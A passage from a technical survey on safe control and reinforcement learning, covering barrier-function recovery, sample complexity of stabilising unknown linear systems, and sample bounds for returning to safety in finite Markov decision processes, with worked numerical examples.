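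Filters also delay the signal, as do actuators. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* that delays can make corrections late and too large, so that the system violates its safety constraint and its input limit at the same time. They base the correction on the state predicted for when the input takes effect. This prediction requires a model of the drift, which the method of Ray and colleagues was meant to work without.

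### Two small simulations

Ray and colleagues tested recovery on a system with one state, x, whose velocity is 1.5x + u, and a safe set from −0.2 to 0.2. The ordinary controller, u = −x, is too weak to stop x from growing. They ran the system from 0.1999, just inside the safe set, and from 0.25, outside it. They report that their algorithm kept the system safe in the first case and brought it back quickly in the second, and they compare it with five adaptive methods. This system satisfies the theorem's condition on inputs. But the evidence for recovery comes from a single starting point in a noiseless simulation, and the simulation covers only 0.25 seconds, which leaves little time for methods that have to learn first. One of the five retrained its neural network only every 0.025 seconds.

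The second experiment combined the correction with reinforcement learning. A simulated vehicle with four states learned to steer through a right turn over 500 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Results were averaged over ten runs. The correction overrode the learner whenever φ was at or below zero. Ray and colleagues prove that this does not bias the learner's estimate of how to improve its policy. They report that the vehicle had no safety violations during training and turned in about as many steps as with REINFORCE, a basic learning method without safety constraints, which took 47 to 50. CPO, a standard method with constraints, took about 80 steps and was sometimes unsafe during training.

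These results do not test the theorem. The vehicle has one input for four states, and the simulation cut the steering command off at a fixed limit, which the theorem does not allow for. The published settings are also inconsistent. The threshold θ is 500, although the barrier function

φ = 200 − 4(r − 50π)² − 0.001(V − 2.5)²

can never exceed 200. Here r is the turning rate and V the sideways speed. Both start at zero, where φ is about −98,500, so by this formula every episode begins far outside the safe set. That cannot be squared with a report of no violations, and at least one of the printed values is presumably wrong.

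### With a known model, the controller can respect input limits

*Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) makes nearly the opposite trade-off. It also considers systems that start outside the safe set, and it includes input limits from the beginning, but its controller requires both f and g to be known. The input must also directly affect the rate of change of φ.

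They start from the usual barrier condition, under which a system outside approaches the boundary without necessarily reaching it, and move the target inwards. The controller aims for φ = r, with r above zero, and makes the distance r − φ shrink at a rate of at least k times its current size. The system is then back in the safe set by time T if

r ≥ (r − φ(x₀)) e^(−kT).

In the worked example, the controller knows that the gain is 1 and must return to x ≤ 1 within 1 time unit, with an input limit of 1.5. If r = 0.1, k must be at least ln 5, or 1.61. φ must initially rise at 0.80, which takes an input of −1.60, more than the actuator can supply. If r = 0.4, k must be at least ln 2, or 0.69. The initial rate is 0.55 and the input is −1.35, which is within the limit. A more distant target makes the return easier because it spreads the effort more evenly over the available time.

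Li and colleagues prove that the controller can always meet both requirements if the condition on φ is compatible with the input limit at every state the system could pass through on its way back. In simple cases, checking the starting state is enough. For a known gain of 0.5, the check would fail for every r and k, which would at least show in advance that the controller could not guarantee a return.

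In their simulation, the controller directly set the velocity of a point-like robot. From ten random starting positions, the robot reached a target disc within the required 6 seconds without hitting any of four obstacles. In a separate comparison, an older method drove the robot into an obstacle after about 5 seconds because it approached more slowly and had too little time to turn away within its input limits.

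A companion paper from the same group, *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, prescribes the whole path of φ and optimises its shape. In a cruise-control simulation, a car that was following too closely started at φ = −16 and had 15 time units to return to safety. The controller used all of that time and needed about 25% less control effort than a method that returned the car early. It also needs a known model, and the paper leaves uncertainty to future work.

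*Learning-based Prescribed-Time Safety for Control of Unknown Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that g and part of the drift are known, and estimates the rest of the drift from N noisy samples with a Gaussian process. The method also handles systems such as robot arms, in which the input changes acceleration first and position only later. The required rate of return to the safe set depends on a factor that grows without limit as the deadline approaches, so the shortfall must vanish by then. The theorem guarantees that a system starting outside the safe set returns by the deadline with probability at least 1 − mδ, where m is the number of unknown components of the drift and δ is the failure probability for each.

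The number of samples matters because the guarantee holds only if the controller can find a suitable input at every moment. The theorem sets no minimum for N, but fewer samples widen the margin of uncertainty that the input has to cover. In the example with r = 0.4, the actuator has 0.15 to spare. Suppose each earlier measurement of the drift near x = 1.4 had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the controller allowed for two standard errors. The controller would then need 48 measurements to find an input within the actuator's limit.

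## How many samples does it take to stabilise an unknown linear system?

Most methods that return a system after a few measurements rely on knowing at least roughly how the inputs act. Without that knowledge, a controller has to learn it from samples. The number it needs is best understood for linear systems, in which the next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu.

The state x has n numbers, the input u has p numbers, and the matrices A and B are unknown. A controller stabilises the system if it brings the state to zero from any start. The simplest kind applies u = Kx with a fixed gain K, which turns the system into x′ = (A + BK)x. The state then tends to zero if every eigenvalue of A + BK has absolute value below 1. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix multiplies the state along certain directions, called modes. A mode with eigenvalue 1.5 grows by 50% per step, and one with eigenvalue 0.5 halves.

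Stabilising an unknown linear system is the linear form of learning to return to a safe set. If the safe set surrounds zero, a stabilised system enters it from any start and eventually stays there. The learner can collect its data from any start, because a linear system that starts twice as far away follows the same path at twice the size. A gain learned on a system that started at zero therefore also works from outside the safe set.

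The match fails once there is noise. Suppose x′ = 1.2x + u + w, where the disturbance w is anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. Even a controller that cancels 1.2x exactly leaves the state anywhere within ±0.3, so no controller can keep the system in a narrower safe set. A gain that keeps 80% of the state at each step also stabilises the system, but disturbances can then push the state out to 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5, beyond a safe set of |x| ≤ 1.

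Input limits are a second difference, because they make distant states of a growing system impossible to recover from, whatever the gain. Stabilisation also has no deadline, so a gain that shrinks the state by only 1% per step counts as stabilising, even though it takes 41 steps to bring the state from 1.5 to 1.

### Stabilising takes less data than identifying

Data from the system x′ = ax + bu under a fixed rule u = −kx determine only a − bk, but that may be enough to stabilise it. Suppose the state is 1.5, the controller applies −0.9, and the next state is 0.9. The input was −0.6 times the state, and the state shrank to 0.6 times its size. The rule u = −0.6x will therefore multiply the state by 0.6 at every step, whatever a and b are. This system can be stabilised after one sample, although identifying a and b takes two.

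*On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (Werner and Peherstorfer, 2022) extends this to n dimensions. Suppose the record contains n linearly independent states. The controller can write any new state as a weighted sum of the recorded states and apply the same weighted sum of the recorded inputs. The next state is then the same weighted sum of the recorded next states. If repeating this mapping shrinks every state towards zero, the controller stabilises every system that fits the data. With fewer than n samples, no single gain stabilises every linear system that could have produced the record. Identifying A and B takes at least n + p samples.

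For 20 states and two inputs, the saving is only two samples, from 22 to 20. The saving can be much larger when the system moves in only a few dimensions, because n counts only those. For example, a simulated fluid flow may have thousands of grid values that all follow a few patterns, and n is then the number of patterns. Werner and Peherstorfer stabilised a simulated flow behind a cylinder with less data than they would have needed to identify a model.

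They prove that n suitable states always exist if the system can be stabilised at all, but a learner may not find them in its first n attempts. If the input in the example had pushed the other way, the next state would have been 2.7. That measurement would show that u = −0.6x fails, but not which inputs would work. It would also fit a = 1.8 and b = 0, a system on which inputs have no effect. The data are also free of noise, and noise can enormously increase the number of samples needed.

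### A weak link makes learning expensive

Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, illustrate the problem with a system of two states and one input:

x₁′ = x₁ + αx₂ + noise
x₂′ = u.

The input sets x₂, and x₂ moves x₁ one step later through the coupling α. To reduce a positive x₁, the controller needs an x₂ with the opposite sign to α, so it has to learn the sign of α. Without noise, it could do so from a single step with a non-zero x₂.

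Now suppose that noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs x₁, and that the controller keeps x₂ at 1. The two possible signs predict values of x₁ that differ by 2α, so each step provides (2α)²/2 = 2α² nats of evidence. As in the earlier example of an unknown input direction, the controller needs at least 3.2 nats if its chance of choosing the wrong sign is to be at most 1% in either case. That takes at least 1.6/α² steps. Averaging the observed changes in x₁ achieves the same error rate in 5.4/α² steps, so the true cost lies between these figures:

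| Coupling α | Steps every method needs | Steps that suffice with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 161 | 542 |
| 0.01 | about 16,100 | about 54,100 |

A coupling one tenth as strong requires a hundred times as many samples. If the coupling strength α can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of samples is enough for every system of this form. Tsiamis and colleagues therefore assume that every link between an input and the states it drives has a strength of at least μ.

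Even then, an input's effect can shrink as it passes from state to state. In a chain of n states, the input drives the last state, which drives the one before it, and so on up to the first. If each link has strength μ < 1, a unit input changes the first state by only μⁿ. Such a system is underactuated, meaning it has fewer inputs than states. Its controllability index κ is the number of steps the inputs need to move the state in every direction. This index is n for the chain and 1 for a system with as many independent inputs as states.

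Tsiamis and colleagues prove that if μ is below 1, a learner that must succeed with probability 1 − δ on every system with index κ needs a number of samples N that satisfies

Nσᵤ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ)),

where σᵤ² limits the average squared input. With μ = 0.5, δ = 1% and σᵤ = 1, a chain of two states requires at least 7 samples, a chain of five requires 449, and a chain of ten requires about 460,000. For twenty states the bound is 480 billion. At fifty samples per second, that would take about 300 years.

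They also prove an upper bound that is at most exponential in κ, so a high dimension is not a problem in itself. If κ grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the number of samples grows only polynomially with n.

The lower bound depends on the limit on input energy and on which states the noise reaches. Doubling the inputs cuts the required number of samples to a quarter. In the hard example, noise disturbs only the first state. If it also disturbed the second state with a standard deviation of 1, the second state would vary by itself, and its effect on the first would reveal the sign of the coupling within a few dozen steps, however long the chain. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether any system is exponentially hard to stabilise when noise reaches every state.

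### A system can be easy to identify and still hard to stabilise

In *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found systems that are hard to learn to stabilise. They compare two chains of states in which the first state is multiplied by r > 1 at each step and noise disturbs every state. In one chain, the input enters only at the far end. The other is identical except that the input also acts directly on the first state, with a small strength m.

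A learner can estimate m to within 0.01, say, from a number of samples that does not depend on the length of the chain. But stabilisation may require far greater accuracy. If v is the strength of each link, no fixed gain stabilises both systems once m exceeds (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n when v is below (r − 1)/2. Zeng and colleagues set m to twice this value and prove that a learner then needs at least

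N ≥ (σ_w²/(2σᵤ²)) ((r − 1)/(2v))^(2n) ln(1/(3δ))

samples, where σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. For r = 1.5, v = 0.125, n = 10, δ = 1% and equal noise and input levels, m is only 0.002 and the bound is 1.8 million samples. In a simulated test, m was the only unknown, and the number of samples that gave a stabilising gain in 90% of 200 runs still grew exponentially with n.

The two systems have very similar matrices but need different gains because the input affects the growing mode much more strongly in the first than in the second. With these numbers, a unit input changes that mode by 0.002 in the first system and by 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in the second. A gain strong enough for the second is therefore about 80 million times too strong for the first.

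This example is less alarming for recovery than the sample count suggests. If the input cannot exceed 1, the growing mode in the weaker system is recoverable only while it is below 0.00000000005, so even a controller with a perfect model could not bring that system back from any appreciable violation. The theorem does not limit the inputs that the finished controller may use.

### Memory can remove the need to tell two systems apart

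A learner needs to distinguish two systems only if no single controller stabilises both. For example, the controller u = −0.21x stabilises x′ = 1.2x + bu both for b = 1, where it multiplies the state by 0.99, and for b = 10, where it multiplies the state by −0.9. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) examines how much more the systems can differ if the shared controller has memory.

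Suppose a system is either x′ = 1.5x + u or x′ = −1.5x + u. A fixed gain on the current state shifts the factors 1.5 and −1.5 by the same amount, so it cannot bring both between −1 and 1. But setting u to −0.8 times the state one step earlier stabilises both systems, so the controller doesn't need samples to identify which one it has. The state then shrinks by about 11% per step in the long run. Zeng and colleagues prove that a fixed gain can stabilise two such systems if their factors differ by less than 2, and a controller that also uses the previous state can do so if they differ by less than 4.

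They also prove that some linear controller with memory stabilises both of the hard systems from 2023. By contrast, no linear controller stabilises both members of a pair that differ in the sign of the coupling, as in the 2022 construction, if the first state grows by itself. The same is true of the scalar system x′ = 1.2x + bu with b = +1 or −1. Memory can thus compensate for an unknown strength but not for an unknown direction. (Nussbaum's method for unknown directions is nonlinear, so the theorem does not apply to it.)

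How much this reduces the number of samples is still open. The proof does not show how much memory a controller needs for the 2023 pair. In numerical tests on related systems of dimension two to five, the differences that controllers using the last three states could tolerate still shrank exponentially as the dimension grew.

### Waiting for data can make the state explode

If the system is growing and nobody can reset it, the state gets larger while the controller passively collects the samples in these bounds, so reducing it takes a larger input. With a growth factor of 1.5, passive observation multiplies the state by about 5 over 4 steps and by about 3,300 over 20. If the state starts at 1 and the input acts on it directly with unit strength, the controller needs an input above about 2.5 to reduce the state after 4 steps, and above about 1,660 after 20.

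With resets, the learner could collect the same 20 samples in five runs of 4 steps, and the state would never grow more than fivefold. Without resets, a method that first identifies all n dimensions may let the state grow exponentially with n. Chen and Hazan proved in 2020 that every general-purpose method incurs losses exponential in n on some system.

A system with many states may have only a few growing modes. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Hu, Wierman and Qu, 2022) presents a method that learns only the k growing modes and lets the others decay.

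1. **Find the growing directions.** The controller applies no input for a while. The growing modes soon dominate the state, so the next k states almost span the directions in which the system grows.
2. **Measure the growth.** The controller projects those states onto the directions it has found and fits a k-by-k matrix that predicts each projected state from the one before.
3. **Test the inputs.** It applies one pulse through each input, waits a few steps and compares the result with the prediction. The difference reveals how that input affects the growing modes. Each pulse is proportional to the current size of the state.
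4. **Cancel the growth.** The controller calculates the input that cancels the growing part of the state. It applies such an input only once every few steps, so that any disturbance to the other modes has time to die out.

Suppose a system has 20 modes at right angles to each other, one growing by a factor of 1.5 at each step and the rest halving. If the state starts with equal parts of all of them, the growing part is 81 times as large as each of the others after four steps, and the state points within about 3 degrees of the growing direction. One more step is used to measure the growth factor, and another to test the input with a pulse. Over the six steps, the growing part increases by a factor of about 11, apart from the effect of the test pulse.

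Hu and colleagues prove that their method stabilises the system after a number of steps proportional to k log n. The state grows at most exponentially in k, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially in n. The theorem covers a random start at distance 1 from zero, so it includes starts outside a smaller safe set. The controller lets such a violation get worse at first while it waits for the growing modes to stand out. During that wait, a system with limited inputs may reach a state from which it can't recover.

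These six steps are consistent with Werner and Peherstorfer's proof that fewer than n samples are never enough. The proof requires one controller to stabilise every linear system that fits the data, including systems with further growing modes that do not show up in the data. Hu and colleagues assume that the learner knows k, which rules those systems out.

They also assume that the inputs have a substantial effect on every growing mode. In the hard chains this effect shrinks exponentially with length, so the constants hidden in "proportional to k log n" can be very large. The method avoids needing exponentially many samples when there are many decaying modes, but it can still need a very large number when the links in the chain are weak.

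The basic theorem also requires as many inputs as growing modes, no noise, and decaying modes that shrink fast enough. If the growing modes have growth factors of 1.5 and 1.1, the factors of all other modes must be below 0.49.

### Noise makes a larger state easier to measure

*Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) extends the method to noisy systems and to systems with fewer inputs than growing modes. Its controller estimates the growing directions from all the recorded states together, because k consecutive noisy states are too unreliable. Before each test pulse, the controller waits until the state is large compared with the noise, since a disturbance of 0.01 is 10% of a state of 0.1 but only 1% of a state of 1. The system's growth therefore makes learning more accurate but also takes the state further from safety.

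If p is the number of inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that the state stays below a bound whose exponent is of order

k log k + log(n − k) + p − log(gap)

until the controller takes over. The gap measures how different the growth factors are, since modes that grow at almost the same rate are hard to separate. In the worst case, this term makes the exponent grow with k². The requirement on decay is also weaker than before. For growth factors of 1.5 and 1.1, the decaying factors need only be below 0.67.

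The method guarantees that the state eventually stays within some bound, which depends on the noise and may not fit inside a given safe set. In simulations with 200 trials per setting, the number of steps grew at most linearly with log n. In one example with 128 states, four growing modes and three inputs, the method needed far fewer steps than two adaptive controllers that had to observe at least 128 steps before they could act.

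### Resets help when the controller cannot see the whole state

Many controllers receive only some combinations of the state's components. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2025) shows that the number of samples can still be independent of n. The learner applies random inputs in many separate runs, each starting at zero, and estimates how an input affects the readings many steps later. By then the decaying modes have faded, so the late responses reveal the growing ones. The total number of samples grows as k² if the system's other properties stay the same.

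The controller has to keep the system stable without knowing the decaying modes. Zhang and colleagues assume that some controller responds weakly enough for any possible feedback through those modes to die out. They argue that any method that ignores the decaying part needs this small-gain condition. If the condition fails, some possible decaying part would destabilise the system, even if the learner knew the growing part perfectly. The result is compatible with the hard pairs of 2023 because the condition guarantees that one controller works for all the remaining possibilities.

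Resets stop growth from carrying over between runs, but they do not limit growth within a run. In one set of simulations, every run lasted 70 steps and growth factors ranged from 1.1 to 2 per step. At a factor of 1.5, 70 steps multiply a state by about two trillion, which no physical machine could withstand.

*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (Toso, Ye and Anderson, 2025) uses policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that improves the gain directly from the costs of trial runs. If the system's state keeps growing, the total cost can be infinite, which leaves the learner unable to compare gains. The method therefore multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ initially small enough that even a controller that does nothing has a finite cost. For a growth factor of 1.5, γ must start below 1/1.5², or about 0.44. The learner then raises γ in stages,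 starting each stage with the gain from the previous one, until the gain stabilises the original system.

They restrict this search to the growing modes by using measurements of the state to which the decaying modes contribute nothing, so those modes no longer need to decay especially fast. The number of samples falls from roughly n²p to roughly k²p. With 128 states and four growing modes, this is about 1,000 times fewer samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The analysis assumes noiseless dynamics and uses many runs from random starting states, so the learner needs resets.

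The table compares the sample counts, where k is the number of growing modes, n the number of states and p the number of inputs. If the inputs are unlimited, the learned gain stabilises the system from any starting state, so the fourth column applies only to the learning phase.

| Result | Main assumptions | Samples | Start while learning | Resets needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and Peherstorfer | No noise; suitable states | n, compared with n + p to identify the system | Any that provides suitable states | No |
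| Tsiamis and colleagues | Noise may miss some states; weak links; limited input energy; no exponential growth | Exponential in κ in the worst case | Zero | No |
| Zeng and colleagues (2023) | Noise in every state; fixed gain; limited input energy | At least exponential in n in the worst case | Zero | No |
| Hu and colleagues | No noise; k known; inputs act strongly on growing modes; other modes decay fast | About k log n | Random, at distance 1 | No |
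| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Bounded noise; k or an upper limit on it known; distinct growth factors | About k log k + log n + p, plus a term for similar growth factors | Zero, extendable to other starts | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Partial, noisy readings; small-gain condition | About k² | Zero in every run | Yes |
| Toso and colleagues | No noise in the dynamics; whole state visible | About k²p | Random | Yes |

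## How many trials does it take with finitely many states and actions?

In a linear system, samples from a few directions determine what happens everywhere, but a Markov decision process with finitely many states need not have any such pattern. The learner may be unable to predict an action's effect in one state from its effect in another, so it has to try every action in every state that matters. With S states and A actions, there are SA state-action pairs to learn about. For example, sorting a fallen robot's postures into 50 states and giving it four movements creates 200 pairs.

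Theorists study a general version of the return problem, called stochastic shortest path, in which a learner must reach a goal while keeping the expected total cost of its steps low. If the goal is the safe set and every step outside it has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the expected number of steps until return. This mapping is an interpretation, because the theorems concern goals in general rather than safety, but under it they cover starts outside the safe set. The theorems treat a run as finished once it reaches the goal, so some known controller must be able to keep the system in the safe set afterwards.

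*Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2021) calls a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The paper assumes that at least one proper policy exists, which for recovery means that there are no dead ends. Even then, a poor policy may never reach the goal, which *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) lists among the main difficulties of exploration in stochastic shortest path problems.

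### Why the count grows with the cube of the return time

Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Reaching Goals is Hard*, worked out how many samples a learner needs if it has a generative model and can therefore sample any action in any state. With a cost of 1 per step, the main term is

B³SA / ε².

B is the expected return time from the worst state under the best policy. From any starting state, the learned policy's expected return time may exceed the best possible by at most ε steps. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only in constants, logarithms and smaller terms. An earlier upper bound by Tarbouriech and colleagues had an extra factor for the number of possible next states.

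With S = 50, A = 4, B = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 200,000 samples before constants and logarithms, or 1,000 for each state-action pair. A single pair shows where the factor B³ comes from. Suppose a movement returns the robot to safety with probability 1/B at each try and otherwise changes nothing, so that a return takes B steps on average. To estimate B to within ε, the learner has to estimate the success rate to within a fraction ε/B. This takes about (B/ε)² successes, and each success takes B tries on average. For B = 10 and ε = 1, that is about 100 successes and 1,000 tries. The factor SA comes from systems in which any one of the pairs might be slightly better than the rest, so the learner has to sample every pair often enough to tell whether it is the best.

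The figure of 200,000 is optimistic because it leaves out two other terms in the upper bound, B²S²A/ε and B²S²A, each of which comes to a million at ε = 1. The upper bound holds for ε below 1 and the lower bound for ε below 1/32. At ε = 0.025, where both bounds apply, the main term is 320 million and the other two add about 41 million.

Much of this effort goes into finding a nearly optimal policy. Finding a policy that merely returns takes a less accurate model, but the errors still have to be limited. If the learner estimates that a movement succeeds 10% of the time and the true rate is zero, a policy that relies on that movement to return will never do so in reality. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that a policy that returns in the estimated model also returns in the real system if the model's errors are small enough compared with one divided by the estimated return time. For example,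 if the estimated return time is 10 steps and the model assigns at most 5% of each action's probability to the wrong next states, the true return time is at most 20 steps. If the model misassigns 10%, the policy might never return.

Given a time limit T, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues can also detect that there is a state from which no policy returns within T steps on average. This takes about S²AT samples, which for T = 20 in the example is again 200,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

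These bounds depend on every step having a cost. If the designer measures cost by energy use instead, lying still may have zero cost. Chen and colleagues consider a state in which the learner can either wait at zero cost or reach the goal immediately at a cost of ½. Suppose the learner has sampled waiting n times and has never left the state. Each step of waiting might still have a chance of about 1/n of leading to the goal at zero cost, or the same chance of leading to a state from which reaching the goal costs 1. The learner should wait in the first case and go straight to the goal in the second. More samples only reduce how large the undetected chance can be, and a policy that waits forever will eventually leave the state however small that chance is. No finite number of samples therefore guarantees an error below ½, unless the learner knows an upper limit on the best policy's return time.

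### A trap that the learner almost never sees

A learner without a generative model has to begin each trial in a given state and take what follows. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case it then needs a number of samples proportional to at least

A^N / ε, where N is the smaller of B (rounded down) and S − 3.

Their proof uses a chain of states. Each trial starts in the same unsafe state, where any action almost always leads straight back to safety but, with a tiny probability p, leads into a chain of N further states. In each of these, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads back to the first state of the chain. The system can leave the chain for the safe set only by taking N correct actions in a row. An example is a robot that needs ten movements to get up and drops flat on its back after any wrong one.

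A controller that knows the correct actions leaves the chain in N steps. With four actions and N = 10, a controller that chooses at random takes about 1.4 million steps on average. Chen and colleagues set p to 4ε/A^N, which for ε = 0.1 is one in 2.6 million, so the learner needs 2.6 million trials on average to enter the chain once. The chain still adds half a step to the random controller's average return time, five times the permitted error, because that controller takes so long to get out. A learner that stops earlier may well never have entered the chain. It then has to guess the correct actions, and any policy it picks is good enough for at most half of the possible chains. A fixed record of earlier trials would probably not include the chain either.

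The table compares the two kinds of access for S = 50, A = 4 and ε = 0.1. The middle column shows the main term without constants and logarithms.

| Return time B | Samples with a generative model | Samples needed without one, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 million | 2.6 million |
| 20 | 160 million | 2.7 trillion |
| 30 | 540 million | 2.9 billion billion |

At B = 10, the exponential bound is still smaller than the number of trials that precision requires, so it doesn't increase the total needed. At B = 20, it is so large that learning is infeasible.

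A generative model helps because the learner can start inside the chain. It can then find every correct action by sampling each action once in each of the ten states, 40 samples in total. Resetting to intermediate states, as in the training of the Tiangong robot, has the same effect.

The exponential bound also depends on the requirement that the learner stop learning and hand over a fixed policy. A controller that kept learning inside the chain could find the correct actions by elimination. It would make at most three mistakes in each state, and each mistake in the i-th state would add i steps, including those needed to get back to that state. With N = 10, it would be out after at most 175 steps. The theorem is therefore much less discouraging for controllers that adapt during a recovery, as long as mistakes only lose time. In an unstable system, two wrong inputs can make return impossible,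 so a controller can't rely on elimination.

### What a rescue is worth

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential term by assuming that in every state the learner can choose a rescue that always leads to the goal and has a fixed cost J. A controller that reaches an unfamiliar state can then choose the rescue instead of guessing. A trap with probability p adds at most pJ to the expected cost, so the learner can ignore any trap for which pJ is below ε. To find the others, it needs on the order of J/ε trials (300 for J = 30 and ε = 0.1) instead of A^N/ε.

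The lower bound becomes B³SA/ε² + J/ε. Chen and colleagues give two upper bounds. A simple method acts for a number of steps roughly proportional to J, then calls for the rescue if it has not reached the goal. It needs about J³SA/ε² samples, or 540 million for the example with B = 10, J = 30 and ε = 0.1. A more refined algorithm reduces the main term to B³SA/ε², which is 20 million, but its bound has a second term, BJ⁴S²A²/ε. That term is 3.2 trillion at these values, so the refined bound is better only for extremely small ε. For longer returns, even the simple method needs far fewer samples than learning without a rescue. With B = 20 and J = 60, its bound is 4.3 billion, compared with at least 2.7 trillion without a rescue. It is still unknown how many samples a learner with a rescue needs.

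In practice, a rescue might be a person who lifts the robot, a tow truck, or a backup controller that works from any state. J = 30 means that the designer considers one rescue as bad as 30 steps outside the safe set. The assumption is demanding because the rescue has to work every time, from every state, and with the same penalty. It doesn't hold for a robot that breaks a leg and needs repair, or for a falling aircraft, which nobody can catch. The trained policy may also call for a rescue, so rescues must remain available after training.

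Chen and colleagues expect similar results if the help only puts the system back in its starting state. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (2023) presents an algorithm for which, with high probability, the number of such resets in K episodes is at most a multiple of √K. A hundred times as many episodes then raises the limit on resets only tenfold.

### Finding the actions that lead to irreversible harm

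If some actions cause harm that no rescue can undo, the learner has to find out which ones they are. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies this problem for a set of machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. If no damage is acceptable, the learner can discard a machine the first time it causes damage. If a machine causes damage in 1% of uses, the learner discards it after 100 uses on average. The learner never discards a harmless machine.

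*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to actions whose harm shows up later. Its barrier-learning algorithm starts with every state-action pair unmarked. It repeatedly picks an unmarked pair at random, samples the result, and marks the pair as unsafe if damage occurs or if every action in the next state is already marked. For a car approaching an obstacle, it first marks actions in the states just before a collision, then actions in the states from which every action leads there, and so on back to the last moment at which braking would have helped.

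A mark is permanent because one observation proves that the action can lead to harm that no later action is sure to prevent. Starting with an empty table matters because, as *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) points out, the equation linking each pair's safety to that of its successors has several solutions. One of them marks every pair as unsafe, even in a system that never causes damage.

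Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples until the algorithm has marked every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) × (SA / p_min) × ln(SA + 1).

Here p_min is a lower limit on the probability of every possible transition, and the lag L is the maximum number of steps that the damage from an unsafe action can stay hidden. With 200 pairs, p_min = 0.1 and L = 5, the bound is about 64,000 samples, and 5.6 times as many are enough with 99% probability. These figures have no hidden constants. They also do not depend on an accuracy ε, because the learner only has to observe that a transition can happen, not estimate its probability.

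Exposure, the number of times the learner picks an unsafe pair, also has a finite expected value, bounded by the same formula. A longer lag delays the marks and so allows more exposure. If the designer tolerates some damage, they must also trade off limiting exposure against keeping useful actions. Suppose a machine may cause damage in at most 10% of uses, and the learner must have at least a 95% chance of keeping any machine with a damage rate below 5%. By the paper's formula, detecting a machine just over the limit takes roughly 150 uses. If the learner must protect only machines with a rate below 1%, roughly 25 uses are enough, but it may also discard many machines with acceptable rates above 1%. During recovery, a discarded action might be the only way back to a safe state.

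An unmarked action may not be a way back. If a robot can lie on the floor forever without damage, the algorithm doesn't mark lying there. The strict version does mark a get-up movement that works 999 times in 1,000 and breaks the robot once. If every way back involves some risk, the algorithm eventually marks them all. Barrier learning thus identifies actions that may cause harm, but the learner still has to find a policy that returns.

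The learner also needs to know p_min to tell when it has finished. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, then 459 samples of a state-action pair will include any particular transition with at least 99% probability. Without a known minimum, the learner can never rule out a harmful transition that is too rare to have appeared yet. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) reviews results showing that guarantees about reaching a target without a time limit, such as a guarantee that a system will eventually return to safety, also require some prior information of this kind. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that with a known p_min, a finite number of samples is enough to observe progress towards the target with high probability. Verifying that a policy reaches the target with certainty is a further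 task. Visit counts of this kind also determine when a learner may rely on a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

The sample bound for barrier learning assumes a generative model, so the learner can cause damage in one sample and begin the next somewhere else. This is harmless in a simulator. Castellano and colleagues ran two million simulated episodes in which a robot moved around a square room with an obstacle in the middle, starting from random states and stopping after a collision or 100 steps. They then trained one learner that avoided the actions marked unsafe and one that did not. The learner that avoided them reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage measured, while the other succeeded in 49 of 100 after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes of further training. Because a collision ended the run, the experiment tested prevention rather than recovery.

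On a physical system, even one damaging sample may be too many. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that some earlier methods avoided damage without outside help by assuming that the learner knew a strictly safe policy in advance, received regular resets and could observe the safety costs. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) replace resets with a mentor. Their learner can also apply what it learns in one state to similar states. They prove that its regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the running time, so it needs help less and less often.

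*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) drops the mentor and lets the learner do nothing when it is unsure. This works if doing nothing is safe, but it often isn't when an unstable system is outside its safe set.

### When the average return time is not enough

A policy that returns in one step 99% of the time and in 1,000 steps otherwise has an average return time of only 11 steps. A designer who cares about the slow returns can use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad run. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, published in September 2026, Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require that

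P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

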